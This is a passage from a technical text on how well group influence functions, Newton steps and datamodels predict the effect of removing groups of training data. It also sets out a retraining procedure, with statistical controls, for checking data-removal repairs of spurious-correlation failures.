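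The Newton step needs a new inverse for every group, whereas group influence needs only one for all groups. Unlike group influence, the Newton step is also not additive, because the curvature to subtract depends on the whole group.

### Seventeen hundred groups per dataset

Koh and colleagues compared group influence with retraining on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam emails, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish). All their models were logistic regressions, which train fast enough to retrain once per group.

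They tried to make the approximation fail by building groups whose removal would change the model a lot. For each dataset, they made 100 groups in each of five ways: examples with similar values of one feature, clusters of similar features, clusters of similar gradients, random examples of one class, and random examples of any class. For each of six test points, they added 100 groups drawn from the training examples with the most positive influence on its loss and 100 from those with the most negative. This gave 1,700 groups per dataset (slightly fewer for MNIST), ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the training data.

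The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 on every dataset, whether the effect was on the prediction for a test point, the loss on a test point, or the total loss on the removed examples. The predicted size of the effect was often badly wrong, and almost always too small. The Newton step, which Koh and colleagues tried on four of the datasets, was much more accurate, with larger errors only on the hospital data. Most of the error on real data therefore comes from the outdated curvature, as in the example with 100 points.

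Two features of the design probably raised the rank correlation. First, the groups differ in size by a factor of 100, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, which both the prediction and retraining would reflect. Koh and colleagues sampled the high-influence groups in stages so that small groups would include both strong and weak ones, which weakens the link between size and effect but doesn't remove it. Second, 1,200 of the 1,700 groups came from the extremes of the influence scores, where the predicted effects lie far apart and are easier to rank. Someone debugging a model who has to choose between ten groups of similar size has a harder task.

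Group influence did not always underestimate the effect. When removing a group lowered the loss on a test point, the prediction could be too large, and this case matters most for debugging. In the same small example, the loss for a test point at 0 is $\theta^2/2$, which falls from 0.02 to 0 when the 20 points at 1 are removed. Group influence multiplies the slope of the loss, 0.2, by the predicted change of −0.16 and gets −0.032, a drop larger than the entire loss. The error arises because the loss flattens as it approaches its minimum, which a linear approximation ignores. For a test point at 1, the loss rises by 0.18, but group influence predicts a rise of only 0.128.

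A debugger can avoid part of this error by predicting the parameters or the margin and then computing the loss from that prediction. Koh and colleagues found that this improved predictions of test loss.

Group influence overestimates the effect of adding data, the opposite of its error for removal. Adding 20 more points at 1 moves the mean from 0.20 to 0.333, a change of 0.133, while group influence predicts 0.16. So someone who plans to collect more photographs of waterbirds on land should expect a smaller change in the model than the formula predicts.

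### Cases in which the ranking fails

Neither the correct ranking nor the underestimation is guaranteed. Koh and colleagues prove a limited result for a group that consists of $r$ copies of one training example $x$. For a two-class linear model, the Newton prediction for the output on a test point is then

$$\frac{\hat{\mathcal I}(S)}{1-r\,c\;x^\top H_{\text{sum}}^{-1}x}$$

where $c$ is the curvature of the example's loss and $H_{\text{sum}}$ is the curvature summed over the training set, including the penalty. The denominator is the share of the curvature in the direction of $x$ that survives the removal. Group influence therefore always errs on the small side in this case, but by a factor that varies from group to group.

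That factor can be very large. Suppose a model with squared loss and a penalty of strength 1 uses two unrelated cues, one appearing in 1,000 identical examples and the other in 21. Removing 20 examples of the common cue leaves 981 of 1,001 units of curvature, so the true effect is 1.02 times the prediction. Removing 20 examples of the rare cue leaves 2 of 22 units, so the true effect is 11 times the prediction. Two groups with the same group influence could therefore differ about elevenfold in their true effects. Koh and colleagues used this mechanism to build a dataset on which the predicted and actual rankings disagree.

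The error in group influence is largest when the group contains nearly all the examples of a cue, and someone debugging a model often wants to remove such a group. For example, every X-ray with a planted tag, stripe or blur belonged to one class, so group influence would probably understate the effect of removing all of them.

When a group affects several parameters at once, even the sign can be wrong. Suppose the output of interest is $\theta_1-\theta_2$, and ten examples determine each parameter. The group contains nine of the ten examples for $\theta_1$, with gradients that sum to 1, and one of the ten for $\theta_2$, with a gradient of 2. Using a curvature of 10 for both parameters, group influence predicts

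$$\frac{1}{10}-\frac{2}{10}=-0.1$$

Removal leaves one unit of curvature for $\theta_1$ and nine for $\theta_2$, so the true change is $1/1-2/9=+0.78$. Koh and colleagues built a similar case with 120 training points in 60 dimensions and groups of only two points. They compared group influence with the Newton step rather than with retraining. Because they searched for the pairs and the test point that would produce the failure, their case shows that it is possible but doesn't show that it is common.

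They leave open why real data behave so much better than the theory guarantees, and whether neural networks do too.

### Redundancy, shared cues and cancellation

Group effects fail to add up for different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

If the members of a group are *redundant*, group influence misses nearly all of their joint effect. In the earlier example with 100 identical points at 1 and a penalty of strength 1, group influence predicts an effect of about 0.0098, while the true effect and the Newton step's prediction are both 0.99.

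*Two groups can carry the same cue.* Suppose 50 of those 100 points came from one website and 50 from another. Removing either half changes $\theta$ from 0.990 to 0.980, so a debugger who tests each website by retraining would conclude that neither matters. Removing both changes $\theta$ to 0. Better estimates of the individual leave-group-out effects would not help, because the true effects are small. The debugger has to group the data by cue instead of by source, or test the two websites together.

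*Opposite effects can cancel.* Suppose 50 images in a group each raise the margin on a slice by 0.2 and 50 others each lower it by 0.2. The group influence is zero, the same as for 100 images that have no effect, but removing only the harmful half has a predicted gain of 10. It is therefore useful to look at the spread of the scores as well as their sum.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this spread as half the variance of the members' influence scores. In the example, it is 0.02 for the mixed group and zero for the inert one. They took random tenths of the MNIST training set, split each into two clusters, and computed how each cluster affected the loss on each of the ten digits. The two clusters' effects across the digits were mostly unrelated (median cosine similarity −0.03), and for some digits they were opposite.

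The spread also indicates how much to trust the prediction, at least for small groups. For random groups of 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between the spread and the squared error of group influence was 0.87 on Dogfish, 0.70 on MNIST and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. For groups of 50%, it fell to between 0.12 and 0.15. Cancellation in the sum is not itself an error, but the curvature effects of the two halves need not cancel, as the example with $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ shows.

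### Why a linear datamodel can still predict a deletion

Datamodels are additive too, yet they can succeed where sums of leave-one-out effects fail. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2023) explain when in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. They treat the output on a test example as a function of which training examples are present. Let $x_i=1$ if example $i$ is in the training set and $x_i=-1$ if it isn't. Any such function is a sum over sets of examples:

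$$f(x)=\sum_{A}c_A\prod_{i\in A}x_i$$

The sets with one member give the linear part, the sets with two give interactions between pairs, and so on. A datamodel fitted without a penalty to random halves of the data recovers the constant and the linear part.

Suppose two photographs are near-copies, and the output is 1 if the training set has at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Then

$$f=\tfrac34+\tfrac14x_1+\tfrac14x_2-\tfrac14x_1x_2$$

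Moving $x_1$ from 1 to −1 changes the linear part by 0.5, so the datamodel gives each photograph a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the true effect of removing both photographs, while the leave-one-out effects are both zero.

The pair term $x_1x_2$ causes no error because it has the same value when both photographs are present as when both are absent. In general, a pair cancels out of the calculation when both of its examples are in the removed group. The errors come from pairs with one example inside the group and one outside, and from larger sets, such as three near-copies that are all removed. Two websites with the same cue produce many pairs with one example from each.

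Larger numbers of copies defeat the datamodel as well. If the output is 1 as long as at least one of $k$ copies is present, each copy gets a score of $2^{1-k}$, and the scores add up to $k\,2^{1-k}$. The true effect of removing all the copies is 1 in every case:

| Copies | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of datamodel scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02 |

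Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the error of the best linear datamodel without fitting one. Their method trains networks on pairs of partly overlapping random subsets and measures how the similarity of the networks' outputs changes with the overlap. As the correlation $\rho$ between the two subsets falls, the linear part's contribution to the similarity shrinks in proportion to $\rho$, that of pair terms shrinks with $\rho^2$, and those of larger sets shrink faster. In the example with two copies, the linear part accounts for two thirds of the variance.

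This kind of check covers only random subsets. A random half of the data almost never lacks a whole group, since the chance of leaving out every example in a group of 100 is $2^{-100}$. The correlation of over 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues found on new random subsets of CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction when a coherent group of thousands of examples is removed.

### Second-order corrections

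Several methods add a correction for the group to influence functions while still requiring little computation. Removing a group changes the parameters, which changes the loss, and a linear approximation can be inaccurate at either step. The methods differ in which of these errors they correct.

Basu and colleagues correct the estimated change in the parameters. When they lower the weight of the group, they raise the weight of the remaining examples so that the total stays the same. This alone multiplies the estimate by $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data. They then add a term that depends on how much the group's average curvature differs from that of the whole training set. In the mean example, the two curvatures are equal, so the added term is zero and the factor $1/0.8$ turns −0.16 into the correct −0.20.

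Basu and colleagues tested the second-order correction with logistic regression on MNIST. When they removed half of the data, it raised the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by over 55%. For deep networks, however, they report that neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate was good across different groups. The derivation assumes a convex loss with a single minimum and a small third derivative.

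Heo and colleagues instead keep the linear estimate of the parameters and correct the loss. Let $d_i=\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$ be the predicted parameter change from removing member $i$ alone. The estimate is

$$\hat{\mathcal I}(S)=\sum_{i\in S}d_i^\top\nabla F(\hat\theta)+\frac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}d_i^\top H_F\,d_j$$

where $H_F$ is the curvature of the target $F$, for example the loss on the error slice. The first sum is group influence. The second runs over all pairs in the group and measures how similarly two examples act on the target.

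For two-class logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that each pair's term is proportional to

$$(\sigma_i-y_i)(\sigma_j-y_j)\times\text{(similarity of the features)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 and $y_i$ is 0 or 1. If the features are similar, two examples of the same class have a positive term and two of different classes have a negative one. Suppose a group consists of near-copies that all harm the slice. Group influence predicts a benefit from removal that grows in proportion to the number of copies. The positive pair terms reduce it, since the loss can't keep falling at the same rate.

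The mean example shows what each correction achieves. The table gives the predicted changes when the 20 points at 1 are removed:

| Estimate | Change in $\theta$ | Loss on a test point at 0 | Loss on a test point at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.20 | −0.020 | +0.180 |
| Group influence | −0.16 | −0.032 | +0.128 |
| Corrected parameters, linear loss (Basu and colleagues) | −0.20 | −0.040 | +0.160 |
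| Linear parameters, corrected loss (Heo and colleagues) | −0.16 | −0.019 | +0.141 |
| Newton step, then the loss itself | −0.20 | −0.020 | +0.180 |

Correcting only the parameters makes the prediction worse for the test point at 0, because the larger step goes further along a line that is too steep. The interaction term nearly fixes that prediction but barely improves the one for the test point at 1. With both corrections, the predictions would be exact here.

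Heo and colleagues tested the estimators on six pairs of a dataset and a model: logistic regression on MNIST, small networks on four datasets, and a ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. Their estimator had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six, up to 0.67 higher than group influence, which correlated strongly with retraining on MNIST but hardly at all on the harder tasks. Adding the correction of Basu and colleagues to the interaction term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of a network's training loss, where the trained parameters need not change smoothly as the group's weight changes. The target loss, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters.

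They chose groups whose effects are hard to estimate additively. For each group, they picked a training example at random and added the 399 others whose predicted class probabilities were closest to its own. On the smallest dataset, the groups had 100 members. They built 50 groups per pair, deleted each in turn, trained a new model from scratch without it and measured the change in average test loss. All the groups in a pair have the same size, so size can't explain the correlation.

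The images within each of these groups have similar predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, two images that the network confidently assigns to the same class have nearly the same predicted probabilities, whatever their backgrounds, so many groups probably consist of a few hundred easy images of a single class. A training group that shares a background or a photographer could behave differently. The experiments also measure the average test loss, not the loss on a failing slice.

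### Weighting the parts of a group separately

Choi and colleagues correct the parameters in a different way. They cluster the gradients of the group's members into a small number of components, typically two. Each component $r$ has its own predicted parameter change $\Delta\theta_r$, and group influence simply adds these up. Choi and colleagues give each one a coefficient:

$$\theta=\hat\theta+\sum_r\alpha_r\,\Delta\theta_r$$

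They choose the coefficients by minimising a quadratic approximation that subtracts the curvature of the removed examples, as the Newton step does. In the mean example, one component is enough, and its best coefficient, 1.25, changes −0.16 into −0.20. With two components, the method can also change the direction of the step, for instance by enlarging the contribution from the part of the group that holds most of a cue's curvature and leaving the other part's nearly unchanged. It then solves for two numbers, whereas a full Newton step solves for every parameter of the network.

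They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 when the predicted values equal the reference values and reflects both the size and the order of the effects. The baseline is the corrected estimate with a single coefficient for the whole group, which was already better than group influence on all three models.

| Model and data | Share removed | One coefficient | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
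| Logistic regression, Dogfish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Small network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The second coefficient halved the unexplained variance on Dogfish, but there was almost no room for improvement on MNIST. Choi and colleagues also found that ordinary Euclidean clustering of the gradients worked as well as clustering that accounts for curvature, and that it cut the time for this step on MNIST from 59 seconds to 0.3 seconds per group.

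These numbers look much better than those of Heo and colleagues for neural networks, but the two studies tested different things. Choi and colleagues drew their groups at random. A random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set has about 50 images from each of the ten classes, and deleting it hardly changes what the network can learn. Koh and colleagues expected group influence to predict well on random groups for this reason, so they built coherent ones instead.

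### Retraining and the proximal response

The two studies also compare their predictions with different references. Heo and colleagues retrain. Choi and colleagues solve another problem, the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which Bae, Ng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* For the removal of a group, it finds the parameters that minimise

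$$\frac1n\sum_{v=1}^{n}D\big(h_\theta(x_v),h_{\hat\theta}(x_v)\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\ell(z_i;\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $D$, the *Bregman divergence* of the loss, measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. It equals the loss at the new output minus the loss's straight-line extrapolation from the old output. The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to their old values, the second removes the group's influence on the model, and the third keeps the parameters close to their old values.

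In the mean example with $\lambda=0$, the minimum is at $\theta=0$, the same answer as retraining. With $\lambda=0.1$, the last term keeps the estimate closer to its original value, so the minimum is at 0.022 and the change is −0.178 instead of −0.20.

For a deep network, retraining from scratch and the proximal response can differ much more. Retraining can reach a different solution with different features, partly by chance. The proximal response describes how the existing network would adjust, while staying near its current state, if the group's influence were removed. It has no randomness from new initial weights.

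Group influence is, by construction, a linear approximation to the proximal response. Choi and colleagues justify using this response as their reference by citing Bae and colleagues, who found that influence estimates for neural networks match it better than they match leave-one-out retraining. The proximal response is reasonable for testing whether a correction handles curvature. But someone who plans to delete the group and retrain needs to know the effect of retraining, and an $R^2$ of 0.975 against the proximal response is no evidence about that.

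### Faster estimates of the same quantity

Other recent work makes attribution cheaper, or more accurate for single examples, without accounting for what changes when many examples leave together.

*Rescaled influence functions*, from a 2025 paper of that name by Rubinstein and Hopkins, take a Newton step for each example and add up the results. In the mean example, the step for one point at 1 is −0.00808, so 20 of them give −0.162, barely better than the −0.160 from ordinary influence functions. With 100 identical points and a penalty, they give 0.0099 when the correct value is 0.99. The rescaling helps when single examples account for a large share of the curvature, as is common when a model has almost as many parameters as training points. In a 2026 follow-up, Rubinstein and Hopkins compare the accuracy of influence functions with that of a single Newton step for the whole group in convex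 problems, and identify conditions under which the Newton step is much more accurate.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) assigns scores directly to groups instead of single examples, and gives grouped versions of influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. Group scores take less computation, but they don't show which members matter, and opposite effects within a group cancel out. For influence functions, the score computed from a group's summed gradient equals the sum of its members' scores, so grouping saves time but doesn't remove the error from outdated curvature.

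*Clustered Influence Functions* (2026), by Badó and Fenech, suits a debugger with many overlapping groups to query. The method clusters compressed versions of the training gradients, multiplies each cluster's average gradient by the inverse Hessian once, and stores the results. To answer a query about a group, it counts how many members fall in each cluster and combines the stored results in those proportions. Choi and colleagues point out that the paper's error analysis concerns how closely the method approximates the linear estimate. A perfect implementation would return that estimate, which is −0.16 in the mean example.

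Any of these could narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen. A Newton step or the component method, which takes more compute per group, could then rank the shortlist.

### Predicting from group sizes alone

A much simpler competitor ignores gradients altogether. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the loss on an attribute group $g$ as a function of how many training examples belong to it, $n_g$, and how many there are in total, $n$:

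$$\ell_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p_g}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q_g}+\delta_g$$

The first term is the benefit of examples from the same group, the second is the benefit of data from any group, and $\delta_g$ is the loss that more data can't remove. One fits the constants by training the model on subsets of different sizes and compositions. A single line of arithmetic then predicts the effect of removing any number of examples from any group.

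The formula is a useful check on attribution methods. If group sizes predict the effects of removal as well as influence scores do, the scores provide no information about those groups beyond their size. Size predicted influence well for the rules that labelled the chemical and disease sentences, but not for the MultiNLI crowdworkers.

But in this form the formula can't describe a harmful group. Both size terms fall as the data grow, so removing examples can only raise the predicted loss or leave it unchanged. Balancing Waterbirds by subsampling keeps every waterbird on land and discards most of the other images. The formula predicts that the loss on waterbirds on land will rise, yet worst-group accuracy went up by almost 28 points. Subsampling changed the share of training images on which the background predicts the label, and no term in the formula represents that share. Predicting from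 group sizes alone is useful for deciding how much data to collect from each group, but debugging a shortcut requires an estimate that can be positive or negative.

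## Checking the prediction by retraining

A debugger can use group influence, a Newton step or a datamodel to pick a candidate group and predict the effect of removing it. Retraining without the group shows whether the prediction was right, but only if the comparison is fair. Suppose worst-group accuracy rises after the debugger deletes 1,000 landbird photographs. Those photographs may have caused the failure, but the gain could also come from the smaller dataset, the changed balance between the classes or a lucky random seed.

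### The procedure

1. Write down the predicted change before retraining, including which attribute groups should gain and which should lose.
2. Set aside evaluation data that played no part in finding the slice, computing the scores or choosing how many examples to remove.
3. Train several networks on the full data and several without the group, using the same recipe and a new random seed each time.
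4. Train as many networks again without an equally large random sample of the whole training set, and as many without an equally large random sample of the same classes.
5. Report the accuracy on every attribute group for all four kinds of network, with the spread between runs.

TRAK and datamodels predict margins, so the debugger has to convert their scores into a prediction about accuracy. For each test image, the predicted change in margin is minus the sum of the removed examples' scores. The image should be classified correctly after retraining if its current margin plus this change is positive. For example, five waterbirds on land with margins of −2.0, −0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 1.5 give an accuracy of 40%. If the removal should raise every margin by 0.5, the second and third images also become correct, and the predicted accuracy is 80%. The direction of the prediction is more reliable than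 its size, because sums of scores often understate the effect of large removals.

The full-data networks in step 3 have to be newly trained. The debugger noticed the slice partly because one network did badly on it, and a second network trained on the same data will do somewhat better on the slice on average. Several runs are necessary even with a large test set. Vary and colleagues point out that all test images share the randomness of a single training run, so averaging over images does not remove it.

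The random samples in step 4 rule out other explanations, such as shorter training. Removing data reduces the number of training steps if the number of epochs stays fixed. Jain and colleagues train on CelebA-Age for up to five epochs with 512 images per step, so removing 10,000 of the 50,000 portraits cuts the maximum from about 490 steps to about 390. Removing a random sample of the same size shortens training by the same amount.

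Removing a sample from the same classes also reproduces the change in class balance. Waterbirds has roughly 3,700 landbirds and 1,100 waterbirds. Deleting 1,000 landbirds raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 29%, so the classifier will probably predict "waterbird" more often on any background. Accuracy on waterbirds on land would then improve no matter which landbirds the debugger deleted. Jain and colleagues compared D3M with random removal from the whole training set and from the majority groups, but only on CelebA-Age. Neither random sample necessarily had the same proportions of young and old people as the images that D3M removed.

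With five seeds, the check takes 20 training runs. Computing D3M's scores takes 100 runs on half the data, so the check requires less than half as much training.

### How small a gain the test can detect

An accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Images in the group | Accuracy | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25, about half of an ImageNet class's test images | 60% | 9.8 points |
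| 133, Waterbirds validation set, waterbirds on land | 58% | 4.3 points |
| 642, Waterbirds test set, waterbirds on land | 58% | 1.9 points |

More seeds don't reduce this error, because every network is tested on the same images. In the ImageNet repairs of Jain and colleagues, for example, the three accuracies for the worse group of red wolves are all multiples of 1/84, which would fit an average of four runs on 21 images. If so, D3M's gain of 30 points is about six images. Even if the removal turned no correct prediction into a wrong one, the standard error of the gain would be about 10 points. The gain is probably real, but its true size could be between 10 and 50 points.

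Comparing two networks image by image gives a smaller error than comparing their accuracies. If the removal corrects $b$ of the $n$ images and spoils $c$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose retraining without the group corrects the predictions on 20 of the 133 validation images and makes 8 others wrong. Accuracy rises by 9.0 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points when the two models are compared image by image. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 5.9 points. The image-by-image comparison requires the individual predictions, so the debugger should save them.

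Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased downward because it is a minimum. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and the evaluation set has 133 images from each, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 76%. The bias is small when one group is far behind the others, as it usually is before a repair. It grows as the groups' accuracies become equal, so the measured gain tends to understate the improvement from a successful repair.

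Choosing the removal size on the same images causes an error in the other direction. Suppose ten sizes all give a true accuracy of 58%. If their measured accuracies varied independently with a standard error of 4.3 points, the highest of the ten would average almost 65%. The actual inflation is smaller because the networks are tested on the same images, but it is the reason to measure the final result on images that were not used to choose the size. Splitting the 133 images in half for this purpose raises the standard error to about 6 points.

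### What each result suggests

| Result of retraining | Likely explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Other data contain the same cue, or the scores are wrong | Remove the group together with similar data |
| Removing random data helps as much | Dataset size or length of training | Train on all the data for the same number of steps |
| Removing random data of the same classes helps as much | Class balance | Reweight the classes and keep the data |
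| The slice improves and another group gets worse | A trade-off between groups | Remove fewer examples, or add data |

No change after retraining is the hardest result to interpret, because the evaluation set may be too small to detect an improvement. With 133 images, a true gain of five points would often go unnoticed.

Even with a large enough evaluation set, the debugger has to distinguish redundant data from a wrong score. One way is to add the suspect group to a small dataset without the cue. If performance on the slice gets worse, the group carries the cue, and the rest of the full training set must carry it too. On Waterbirds, the small dataset could be the balanced subset of 224 images. This test takes little compute, but a group can do more harm in a small dataset than in a large one, so the size of the effect does not carry over to the full training set.

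Another way to check is to remove groups in pairs. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four training groups, in which the output is 1 if the data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Removing any single group leaves the output at 1. Removing groups 1 and 2 together, or 3 and 4 together, changes it to 0, while removing any of the other four pairs does not. Testing every single group and every pair takes ten retrainings, not counting repeats with new seeds. The number of pairs grows quickly with more groups, so the debugger needs a reason to suspect particular pairs.

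### Losses in other groups

Worst-group accuracy can rise while other groups lose. Jain and colleagues report the worst group and the average over all groups, from which one can compute the average of the remaining groups:

| Task | Other groups, plain training | Other groups, after D3M |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| CelebA-Blond | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 83.7% | 82.8% |

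D3M's large gains on the worst group therefore came with losses elsewhere on three of the four tasks. On CelebA-Blond, most people would accept an average loss of three points for a gain of 44, but an average over three groups could include a loss of ten points in one of them, and Jain and colleagues don't report the groups separately. A different group may also become the worst after the removal.

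On ImageNet, a repair can lower accuracy on other classes. After the red wolf repair, accuracy rose on the worse half of the class, and on the better half it rose from about 71% to 79%. This could mean that the network recognises red wolves better, or that it now predicts "red wolf" more often and mislabels other animals. Overall accuracy fell by 0.26 points, or 130 test images. The repaired class has only 50 test images, so the loss must include other classes. Counting the images wrongly labelled "red wolf" before and after the removal would help to distinguish the two explanations.

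A repair can also make the network rely more on a shortcut for which nobody has defined groups. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with several controlled spurious cues. On UrbanCars and ImageNet, they found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Their experiments cover shortcut mitigation methods in general. Data removal could have the same effect if deleting images with a misleading background leaves a training set in which another cue, such as an object next to the car, predicts the label just as well.

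The four attribute groups of Waterbirds can't reveal such a shift, because they separate the images only by bird and background. The debugger would need evaluation data in which the second cue also varies. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) similarly criticizes the standard evaluation for mainly confirming that a model avoids the known shortcuts. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) adds that there has been no theory of when fixing one shortcut amplifies another. It also cites a proof by Lin and colleagues (2022) that training data alone cannot identify shortcuts, because two causal models can produce the same data but differ in which feature will stay reliable.

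### The linear datamodeling score and its blind spot

Most researchers test attribution methods with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the measure that gave TRAK 0.355 on CIFAR-10. For a test example $z$ and random training subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of a fixed size, it is

$$\text{LDS}(z)=\rho\Big(\big\{\bar f(z;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^M,\;\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau(z)_i\Big\}_{j=1}^M\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and $\bar f(z;S_j)$ is the average margin on $z$ over several networks trained on $S_j$. As *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) specifies, every subset is a uniform random draw.

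Random subsets hardly vary in how much of a coherent group they contain. A random half of the 50,000 CelebA-Age training images, for example, contains about 5,000 of the 10,000 portraits that D3M removed, with a standard deviation of only 45. The LDS therefore measures the effect of changing the number of these portraits by about 1%, whereas the repair removes them all.

A method can therefore have an almost perfect LDS and still mispredict the effect of removing a group. Suppose each of the 10,000 portraits lowers the margin on a test image by 0.0005, so that removing them all raises it by 5. Every training image also has its own effect, positive or negative, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Across random halves, these individual effects make the margin vary with a standard deviation of 1.1, while the shared effect contributes a standard deviation of only 0.02. A method that captures the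 individual effects and misses the shared one would have an LDS above 0.99, but it would predict that removing all the portraits changes the margin by nearly zero instead of 5.

The effects add up exactly in this calculation. When they don't, the LDS can fail in another way, because it only tests predictions that are sums of scores. In the four-group example, the groups have symmetrical roles, so a symmetrical method gives them equal scores and predicts the same output for all six pairs. But training on one group from each side gives 1, while training on groups 1 and 2 alone gives 0.

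The LDS is still useful for comparing methods, and the way researchers handle its noise is relevant to any retraining test. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times on each subset and reports bootstrap confidence intervals, which come from repeating the analysis on resampled results. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it. They train at least two networks per subset, measure the variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ between networks trained on the same subset, and compute

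$$\sigma_F^2=\operatorname{Var}(\bar f)-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{R}$$

where $R$ is the number of networks per subset and $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance that the data cause. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43 between $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$, a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as 0.28 with two networks per subset, and even 20 networks would leave it about 8% too low. The correction removes this error on average. On a sentence-pair task with BERT, the ratio is only 0.19, so a single run per subset lowers the correlation by about 8%. Text classifiers may need fewer seeds than image classifiers, though this is a single comparison.

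A rank correlation estimated from few subsets is also biased. Vary and colleagues correct for this too, and their corrected estimate from 32 subsets was as accurate as an uncorrected one from 96. Both corrections could be used to test an attribution method on a few dozen coherent groups, although Vary and colleagues used random subsets in their experiments.

### Tests on coherent and top-scored groups

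Koh and colleagues tested coherent groups thoroughly, but only in linear models. Heo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for deep networks. In their harder tasks, group influence hardly correlated with the results of retraining on coherent groups. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as influence functions. With 50 groups per task, correlations vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the gap of up to 0.67 between these sums and the estimator with an interaction term is far too large to be noise.

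The results may somewhat understate TRAK's accuracy. Heo and colleagues describe projecting to 2,048 dimensions but don't mention averaging over several networks, which improves TRAK considerably. They also describe retraining one network per group, and noise in the retraining lowers the correlation for every method. Neither point explains why the interaction term helped so much, since the estimator with that term was subject to the same noise.

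By contrast, the random groups of Choi and colleagues were easy to rank. On logistic regression and a small network, their corrected estimates had median rank correlations of 0.98 or higher. Part of this difference arises because they compared their estimates with the proximal response instead of with retraining.

Heo and colleagues also tested sets of top-scored examples, but they selected data to train on instead of data to remove. They trained a small network on the images with the most helpful individual scores from a set of 5,000 handwritten digits. It did worse than a network trained on the same number of random images, because small selections contained only a few of the ten classes.

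The same thing happened with a language model. They selected 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks, and averaged the results over five seeds:

| Task | Random selection | Highest individual scores | Scores with interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 46.8% | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 56.5% | 48.7% | 63.4% |
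| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 75.8% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 63.0% | 57.3% | 66.9% |

Selecting by highest individual score gave a lower average than random selection on six of the seven tasks, though on two of those six the difference was within the variation between seeds. Without random selection for comparison, a developer might have thought 57.3% was a reasonable result.

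The scores do better in tests that remove the top-scored examples. In Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov's experiment with BERT, removing the examples that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence far more than removing random examples did. But each removal targeted a single prediction. Someone debugging a model who removes a group to repair a slice needs the effect to hold across many test examples, including new ones.

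### Other seeds, other architectures and independent replication

A removal set might help only the network that produced the scores. D3M's results provide some evidence that the benefit extends to new seeds, because Jain and colleagues average the scores over 100 networks and then train a new one. They don't report how much the main results vary between runs.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) gives an idea of the variation, reporting worst-group accuracies for plain training of 45.9 ± 1.5% on Waterbirds and 43.4 ± 2.5% on CelebA. If these ranges are standard deviations between runs, the difference between two single CelebA runs has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. For the difference between two five-run averages, it falls to 1.6. Repaired models may vary more. The paper's own method, which adjusts a trained network without retraining it, reached 63.8 ± 4.0% on Waterbirds.

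Results differ much more between research groups than between runs. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* and Jain and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, but their worst-group accuracies for plain training differ by 12 points. A debugger should therefore always train the baseline with the same code as the repaired network.

Jain and colleagues did not test whether a removal set chosen with one architecture helps another. On the image tasks, they used a ResNet-18 to score and to retrain for every method. Heo and colleagues also scored and retrained with the same architecture in each experiment, so it is unclear whether the 10,000 CelebA-Age portraits are harmful in general or only to a small network trained for five epochs. Portraits with a wrong age label would probably harm any network, but correctly labelled portraits that strengthen the link between age and gender may do less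 harm to a network that already has good features for age.

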